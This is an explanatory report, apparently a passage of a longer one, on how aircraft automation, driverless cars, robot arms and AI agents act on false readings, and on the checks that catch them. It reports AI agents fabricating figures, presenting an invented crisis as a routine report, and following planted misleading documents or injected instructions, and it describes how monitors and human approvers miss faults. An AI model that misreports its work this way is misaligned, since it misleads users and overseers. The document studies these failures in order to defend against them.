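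In one of these incidents, a web service returned an error page, but a software bug stored the page as ordinary data, which hid the failure. A language model then wrote an analysis of a crisis it had invented at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine report. The autothrottle also acted on false data, but it could not have hidden the fault by producing a convincing explanation for the false height.

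On Flight 1951, the falling speed eventually exposed the fault, but too late. A false figure in a report may never produce such a sign, or only after someone has acted on it.

An agent that questions a tool output and then repeats it is unlike the autothrottle, which could not question its reading. The crew is a closer match, since the safety pilot reported a radio altimeter failure and the crew continued the approach. But they did not know that the altimeter affected the thrust, and knowing this could have changed what they did. By contrast, Qwen3-30B-Think already had the correct number in its reasoning in 259 runs, so giving it the same number from a second source might not have changed its answer.

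## Do driverless vehicles and robots depend on single sensors in the same way?

Driverless vehicles and robots can depend on one sensor as heavily as the autothrottle on Flight 1951 did, even when they receive data from several. Engineers wrote the autothrottle's dependence into its logic, but a learned controller, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, can develop such a dependence during training without its developers choosing it.

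### How training can favour one sensor

A self-driving car may carry cameras, radar, lidar and a satellite navigation receiver. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network typically turns each sensor's data into sets of numbers called features, places them on a shared overhead map of the surroundings, and combines them. Early designs joined or added the features. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) points out that this assumes the sensors are about equally reliable. Other designs learn how much weight to give each sensor at each place on the map.

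Training often makes a network rely on some sensors more than others. *MOSAIC* (2026), a study of networks with several kinds of input, summarises earlier research on the cause, which it calls greedy learning. The network first fits whichever sensor is easiest to learn from, and the others remain undertrained. The combined network can even perform worse than the best single-sensor network.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle as

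estimate = w₁ × lidar feature + w₂ × camera feature

For an obstacle at 50 metres, the lidar feature is 50 and the camera feature is 10. Both are exact, but the camera's is on a smaller scale. The weights start at zero, and each training step changes each weight in proportion to the error times its feature, so the lidar weight grows five times as fast. Once the estimate is correct, the error is zero and both weights stop changing, at w₁ ≈ 0.96 and w₂ ≈ 0.19. Lidar then contributes about 48 of the 50 metres and the camera about 2. If the lidar falsely reads 200 metres, the estimate jumps to about 194 metres, although the camera feature is still correct.

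Lidar is often the favoured sensor in real systems too. *LiteFusion* (2025) identifies excessive reliance on lidar as a problem in current detectors that combine it with cameras. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) warns that a controller dominated by one sensor can become fragile when that sensor fails.

A common remedy is to randomly withhold a sensor's data during training. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), the network receives both camera and lidar data half the time, only camera data a quarter of the time and only lidar data the other quarter, so it has to learn something useful from each sensor.

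This prepares a network for missing data, but not necessarily for false data. With the same training schedule, the simplified network above would give both sensors equal influence, and a false lidar distance of 200 metres would still produce an estimate of 150 metres. The network would also estimate 60 metres when both sensors worked and 30 when one was missing, because its fixed weights are a compromise between the two cases. A real network can learn to change its weights when a sensor goes blank, but it has no such cue when a false reading is plausible.

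An engineer could find the autothrottle's dependence on one sensor by reading its rule, but a learned controller's dependence is spread across many weights and takes experiments to find. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in three collections of driving data. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 percent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. Lidar also mattered more for objects behind the car than for those in front. A car could therefore handle a lidar fault well in one situation and badly in another, so a single test would reveal little about its dependence on lidar.

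### What happens when a sensor fails?

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One camera showed the whole scene and another was on the robot's wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera's picture or froze it, so that the model kept receiving the same old picture. The other camera worked normally, and the models also received readings of the arm's joint positions.

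The table gives results for 150 simulated attempts in each condition, with the fault present from the start.

| Fault | π0.5: task completed | GR00T: task completed | π0.5: moved another object by more than 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 44.7% | 14.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 7.3% | 39.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
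| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

The frozen picture was the more harmful fault in every row. It is also more like the false height on Flight 1951, because it looks like an ordinary picture and was correct a moment earlier. With the wrist camera frozen, π0.5 pressed against something with sustained high force in 36 percent of attempts, and in none when the picture was black.

Suh and colleagues measured success and physical harm, not fault detection, but the arm's movements give no sign that the models detected the frozen picture. As on Flight 1951, the response looked normal at first. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the models moved the arm in almost exactly the same direction as they would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were almost unrelated.

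The joint readings could have exposed the fault, because a wrist camera's view has to change when the arm moves, but they helped little. When the scene camera was black, they raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 12.0 for GR00T. When it was frozen, the gains were only 1.4 and 6.6 points. A second source of information was not enough because nothing made the models compare it with the first.

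When π0.5 controlled a real robot putting a block in a bowl, it succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine of ten with the scene camera's image black, and five of ten with that image frozen. It failed every attempt when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Ten attempts per condition are too few for precise success rates, but the difference between the cameras is clear.

Driving systems also vary in how well they withstand a fault. *PriorEye* (2026) reports that in a simulated driving test, heavy mud on the front camera reduced a model's score by 53.2 percent. When the model could also use stored images of the same place, which the mud could not affect, the loss was 32.5 percent. But the stored images could also be wrong. When the researchers corrupted them, one version of the system lost 19.6 percent of its score, while a version with a second kind of memory lost 6.8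 percent.

*MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector whose developers withheld sensors during training. The detector kept 85.2 percent of its average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds objects, after losing every camera, but only 67.3 percent after losing lidar. It did better than the robot models, though the tasks are different and a missing sensor is easier to recognise than one that gives false readings.

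A detector's score can also be a poor guide to how a vehicle will drive, so testing only the detector can miss dangerous faults. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), researchers disturbed camera or lidar data while real vehicles were driving. Lidar faults mostly ended in collisions, some of them when the detector appeared barely affected. The runs began normally and then deteriorated.

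### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras for driving. Most large Chinese carmakers combine cameras with other sensors, often including lidar. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that an AI system compiled from public information, covers the arguments on both sides. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting sensor readings create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than having one kind of sensor. Tesla also developed its own precise radar but gave it up on the grounds that it added more noise than useful information. Supporters of using several kinds of sensor reply that lidar covers rare conditions in which cameras fail. Cost is now a weaker objection, because lidar units in China cost on the order of a thousand yuan.

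Tesla's argument about noise is correct if the software combines the sensors badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera's distance estimate is typically wrong by 2 metres in clear weather and 20 metres in fog, while a radar's is wrong by 6 metres in both. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the combined estimate is:

| Method | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2.0 m | 20.0 m |
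| Plain average of both | 3.2 m | 10.4 m |
| 90% camera and 10% radar, the best weights for clear weather | 1.9 m | 18.0 m |
| Best weights for the current weather | 1.9 m | 5.7 m |

In clear weather, a plain average of the camera and radar readings is less accurate than the camera alone, as Tesla's argument implies, and even the best weighting is barely more accurate. In fog, adding radar helps greatly, but only if the system detects that its camera has become unreliable and changes the weights. Otherwise, it reduces the error by only a tenth.

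The argument about conflict between sensors is weaker. A car with only one kind of sensor avoids disagreements between different kinds, but it also loses the warning that such a disagreement gives when something is wrong. Several cameras do not fully replace a second kind of sensor, because glare or fog can affect them all. This would be a common-cause failure, like the frozen sensors on Flight 888T.

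Musk's position may have been less absolute. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no available radar was good enough. If that account is right, the dispute is partly about the quality of Tesla's radar at the time.

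### The US inquiry into Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that a person has to supervise. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. It closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which records nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured one.

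FSD includes software that is supposed to warn the driver when camera visibility is too poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the lack of radar. It resembles the fault on Flight 1951, where the altimeter continued to label its faulty readings as normal.

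Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla may have missed other crashes because gaps in its data prevented it from identifying them consistently.

NHTSA has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) is also examining six more recent incidents.

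In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. It also asked why Tesla changed its warning about degraded cameras in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. Another request concerns fifteen public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

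Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 discussed the investigation without mentioning a recall or any other outcome.

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can miss a failure of its own cameras, but weaker evidence on the wider dispute, because they do not show how often similar cars with radar would have crashed in the same conditions.

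### When someone falsifies the signal

Satellite navigation has given airliners many false readings in recent years, some caused deliberately. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position. In the terms used for Flight 1951, jamming usually causes an announced failure and spoofing can cause a silent one. The International Air Transport Association notes in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that spoofing is harder for crews to detect than jamming and sometimes triggers no cockpit warning.

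IATA's data show that aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 times in 2025 (provisional). These figures cover losses from all causes, not just spoofing. The Swiss aviation office, FOCA, received about 4,000 reports of GPS interference in 2024, up from 230 in 2020. The figure usually cited for spoofing alone is about 6,000 events, reported by EASA, but secondary accounts disagree about the year. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives 2024, while RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) gives 2025 and adds that a quarter occurred during approach.

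Many systems on an aircraft use its position, so an error in it spreads. One of these systems warns pilots of high ground by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can produce a "pull up" command when there is no danger. ABC 17 News quotes the head of an international pilots' federation, who fears that pilots will become used to such warnings and stop trusting them. IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, so the fault can continue after the interference stops.

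Comparing two satellite receivers offers little protection, because the same counterfeit signal can reach both. EASA (2026) advises crews to check their position with equipment that does not use satellites, such as radio beacons on the ground. It also looks for spoofing in recorded flight data by calculating the speed between reported positions. An aircraft that seems to move 50 kilometres in ten seconds would be flying at 18,000 kilometres per hour, so at least one position must be false. A false position that changes at a believable speed would pass this test.

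Deliberate attacks on road vehicles pose a similar problem for sensor fusion. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites attacks on lidar from 2019 and 2023, and a 2021 study of physical objects designed to escape detection by both cameras and lidar. Combining sensors makes an attack on one sensor harder if the controller gives enough weight to the others. But unlike accidental faults, attacks can be designed to deceive cameras and lidar with the same object.

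## Which checks stop an agent from acting on a false reading?

The most effective checks block a suspect reading instead of leaving the decision to the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested a program that withholds a tool's output if it fails a consistency check. Wrong answers fell from 74.0 to 1.7 percent. When the program only warned the model about the failure, 70.1 percent of answers were still wrong. But when the program withholds output, the agent often gives no answer.

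### Instructions and labels

The easiest remedy is to give the agent an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three with six models: weigh each tool output against what the agent already knows ("compare"), make further tool calls when something conflicts ("verify"), and report conflicts to the user ("disclose").

| Instruction | Search: false answers adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results | Arithmetic: false answers adopted | Arithmetic: accuracy with correct results |
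|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

"Verify" was the best of the three instructions because it barely reduced accuracy, though the agents still adopted nearly a third of the false calculations. "Compare" worked better in search but also made agents doubt correct results. It lowered adoption by 7.8 percentage points when the results were false and accuracy by 3.3 points when they were correct. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction helps overall only when more than 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 30 percent of searches return false results, a rate few people would accept from a search engine.

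Other instructions had less effect. Kraishan told two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models treated silent failures as a problem in 59.6 percent of trials with this instruction and 60.6 percent without it. Sun and colleagues had found that a short warning helped, but their models only had to judge a single result, while Kraishan's were in the middle of a longer task.

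Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, and the agents gave almost as many correct answers as before. The improvement came mostly from faults that produced an error message. When a tool returned only part of the data, fabrications went from 38 to 40 percent, probably because an agent can't apply the instruction to a gap it hasn't detected.

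Labels on the tool's output also had little effect. Yang and colleagues marked false search results as having low or high reliability and told the agents to take this into account. The "Low" label reduced adoption of the false results only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent, and with "High" it was 74.9 percent, although the agents in this test had no correct search result to use instead. The autothrottle on Flight 1951, by contrast, relied completely on the labels attached to its readings.

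### Changing the model

Developers can also train a model to resist false results. Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on search tasks, but they worked poorly. The most consistent was direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of responses to the same false result and trains it to prefer the one that resists. The largest improvement was for Qwen3-30B, which adopted false results 78.4 percent of the time, down from 83.1 percent, but its accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points.

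Training on good examples could even make a model worse. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on successful runs, including some in which an agent had resisted a false result, the rate at which it adopted false results rose from 68.8 to 78.6 percent, and its accuracy when given correct results fell from 94.5 to 85.6 percent. These were small training runs on small models, so they do not show what a leading developer could achieve.

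Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after a tool gave false arithmetic results and after it gave true ones, then added a multiple of that difference as the model wrote its answer. On 100 new problems, a small multiple made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately. Two other models also adopted fewer false results but did not gain similar accuracy, so they often gave a different wrong answer or none. At the strongest setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right.

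### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that reviews an agent's final answer before the user receives it. The monitor combines ordinary code with a second, stronger language model:

1. Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs. If the answer contains no figures, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
2. For a total, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
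3. The second model checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. The second model also monitors the agent's steps after an error appears. With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

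The code matters because language models are bad at telling whether an answer is false. In an early version, the second model decided this by itself. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

When the data was partial, the monitor reduced fabrications only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. If a tool returns half the rows and the agent adds them up correctly, the total matches the rows, so the monitor finds no error. It checks the answer against the tool's output and can't detect that the output itself is wrong or incomplete. A monitor of this kind would not have flagged the autothrottle on Flight 1951, which cut the thrust after receiving a reading of -8 feet.

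### Checking before acting

An error message can be false too. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry would then pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) used a program to check whether the action had already taken effect before allowing a retry.

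In a simulated task that included sending a welcome message to a new customer, agents that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72 percent of runs at the highest fault rate, compared with 20 percent for agents that checked first. In a separate comparison, agents that checked and never retried did at least as well as those that checked and retried. The study used one model, two tasks and 25 runs per condition, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the differences at the highest fault rate are too large to be due to chance.

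A gate is a stricter check, a short piece of code that compares a proposed action with the relevant records and blocks it if it breaks a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates to a simulated airline's customer service agent. Without them, the agent's tools would carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. One gate blocked the cancellation of bookings that the airline's rules did not allow a customer to cancel. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0 percent of tasks correctly, up from 29.6 percent. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent.

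Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 blocks, and success was slightly higher without it. A gate enforces its rules even when they are written incorrectly. Even a correct block does not guarantee success. In one task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent never found a permitted way to finish.

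Gates can also stop an agent from acting on a customer's false claims. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the cancellation check handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16. The gate worked because it read the booking record instead of relying on what the customer said. A gate offers no protection if the record is wrong. The stock agent that bought 400 unwanted boxes of paper relied on a count of 12 from an outdated cache, and a gate that read the same cache would have let the order through.

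### Testing the tool itself

Dip and colleagues check the tool's output before the agent can use it. Many tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. An API can ignore part of a request and still return a well-formed answer. When Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, 11 failed silently in at least one way. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

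Their main test relies on a fact about counting. The records that meet a condition and the records that do not must add up to the total:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples. Of these, 250 passed quality control, and 90 of those 250 are tumours. An agent asks how many samples passed and are tumours, but the API ignores the filter for tumours and returns 250. The program around the agent then sends two more requests:

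| Request | Working API | API that ignores the tumour filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and tumour | 90 | 250 |
| Passed and not tumour | 160 | 250 |
| Passed | 250 | 250 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes, 90 + 160 = 250 | No, 250 + 250 = 500 |

The program has to repeat the test for each condition. If it tested only the quality control filter here, it would get 250 samples that passed and 150 that did not, which add up to the total of 400.

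When a count fails, the program sends the request again. If the count fails a second time, the program removes it from the output and accepts only a count that has passed. If the agent keeps offering other numbers, the program answers that the count cannot be determined. The table gives the averages for seven models:

| What the program does after a failed test | Wrong answers with a faulty API | Range across models | Correct answers with a working API |
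|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent and says it may decline to give a number | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

After a warning, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Yet in an earlier version of the test, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4 percent of the runs with a warning. Letting the agents decline to answer helped greatly, which suggests that many models treat giving a number as part of the task. But the effect varied too much between models for this permission to be a dependable safeguard.

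Three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, gave wrong counts in 59.0 to 89.4 percent of runs without the test. A warning alone cut one model's rate to 11.3 percent, but another model did slightly worse with it. Withholding kept wrong counts to at most 1.4 percent of runs for all three.

The cost is in answers. Suppose the API is faulty for a quarter of all tasks. Without the test, the seven models answer 90 percent of the tasks and 24.6 percent of their answers are wrong. With it, they answer 67 percent and 3.3 percent of the answers are wrong. In 1,000 tasks, that is about 22 wrong answers instead of 221. The agents also lose some correct answers, because without the test they sometimes find the right count despite the fault:

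0.25 × (16.4% − 2.4%) = 3.5%

or 35 tasks in 1,000. Giving up 35 correct answers to avoid about 200 wrong ones is a good trade in most work.

The test misses some faults. If the API counts "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours in every request, the numbers still add up. When Dip and colleagues tried six kinds of fault they had not designed the test for, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, and it also reduced correct answers from 38.9 to 19.0 percent. The test can also raise a false alarm. If 20 of the 250 samples have no recorded type, an API may leave them out of both groups, so the counts of 90 and 140 add up to 230 instead of 250.

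Another version of the program tried to repair a failed count by calculating it a different way. With the new faults, it marked 49 wrong counts as verified. This is worse than giving no answer, because a user cannot tell the wrong counts from the correct ones.

An API that reports the error is better still. Dip and colleagues gave agents instructions with one wrong filter name for each of nine public APIs. The agents gave a correct count in only 3.5 percent of runs. That rose to 70.8 percent when a program checked each request against the API's published list of filters and rejected unknown names. The rejection exposed an error that had been silent, so the agents could look for the right name.

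### When two sources are really one

A second source is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a report supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds that it is true to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to one, a probability of 96 percent. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the odds are only three to one, or 75 percent.

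In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles nearly matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication. An agent that finds two copies of the same article through separate searches still has only one source.

Language models often count copies of a single report as extra evidence. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had almost no evidence except the reports. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims and phi4 accepted 21 percent. With three identical copies under different outlets' names, Llama 3.2 accepted 71 percent and phi4 accepted 90 percent. A note explaining that the copies came from a single story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5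 Pro, a stronger model, accepted 76 percent without the note and none with it. All four models are well behind those of December 2026.

A program can remove copied reports before the model reads them. In one test, researchers inserted claims into real articles, and phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false ones. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9 percent. Removing the copies also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

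Someone who wants to deceive an agent can reword the copies. Comparing the wording linked none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared the names in the articles, because a rewrite rarely mentions people or places missing from the original, while an independent report usually does. With this test added, phi4 accepted 14 percent of the false claims in rewritten articles, but 34 percent when the rewrites included invented details. Neither test can detect outlets that agree on a lie and write about it separately.

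*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs graders to trace each source back to where its evidence came from. Two articles based on one press release are not independent, unlike reports from two reporters who each witnessed the event. The same rule applies to groups of agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed and decided by majority vote accepted a rumour more than half the time. They did no better when another model with access to the original material reviewed the decision.

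An attacker can plant the same text where both of an agent's searches will find it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,933 misleading documents and tested them on agents that write long research reports, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. Models consistently identified the documents as misleading when asked directly, but the agents' reports could still adopt the documents' false conclusions. Checks before and after the research made this less common but did not stop it. *EchoSpec* (2026) found that search agents trained by trial and error also follow reworded copies of a false claim.

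Planted text can also contain instructions, such as an order to forward a file. Comparing sources does little against these, because the agent may obey an instruction without treating it as a claim to check. A gate can still block the resulting action if a rule forbids it.

### Can a person be the cross-check?

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well this works with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

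People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of these seven and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions. A public post saying that the user was travelling had the lowest approval rate of the seven, at 20.6 percent, but 35.3 percent let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. In another group, a language model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven, and people approved 46.1 percent of them. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts, although they would also face far more requests.

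People review permission requests less carefully when they get many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the requests from Claude Code, a programming agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic compared people with an automatic classifier. Hyrax reports that people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. People caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the comparison to justify replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in the result, but the difference is very large.

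Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. Attackers may also try to tire reviewers or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

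These studies tested whether people stop unwanted actions. A false reading is harder to catch because the action can be what the user wanted. If the stock agent asks "Order 400 boxes of paper?", the manager sees a normal request for a Friday evening. Even if the agent adds that only 12 boxes are left, the manager is judging the order by the same false figure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A person can independently check the reading only if they have information the agent lacks, such as that a delivery arrived that afternoon.

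People review an agent's proposals better when they see more of the context. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, but rejecting it shows that they read it.

### What to do when sources disagree

If the agent only has to report a figure, it should give both values and their sources, or say that it cannot determine the answer. If it has to act, the decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions in this way. A program blocks the most dangerous actions, allows those with little risk and sends the rest to a person. This also means people get fewer requests and can give each one more attention.

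Suppose the stock agent finds a count of 12 in one source and 412 in another. An unnecessary order costs the shop $4,000, and running out of paper costs $500. A second supplier charges $60 extra for an order that the shop can cancel on Monday. The expected cost of each choice depends on how likely it is that the stock is really low:

| Chance that the stock is low | Order now | Wait | Place the order that can be cancelled |
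|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,600 | $50 | $60 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $250 | $60 |
| 99% | $40 | $495 | $60 |

The reversible order is the cheapest choice whenever the chance is between 12 and 98.5 percent. To choose it, an agent only needs to know that it is unsure which source is right.

Asking the manager may take even less work, if the question includes both conflicting records: "The inventory system showed 12 boxes at noon, but the delivery records show that 400 arrived this afternoon. Should I still order?" *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. The manager would then know, before deciding, that the supplier does not accept cancellations.
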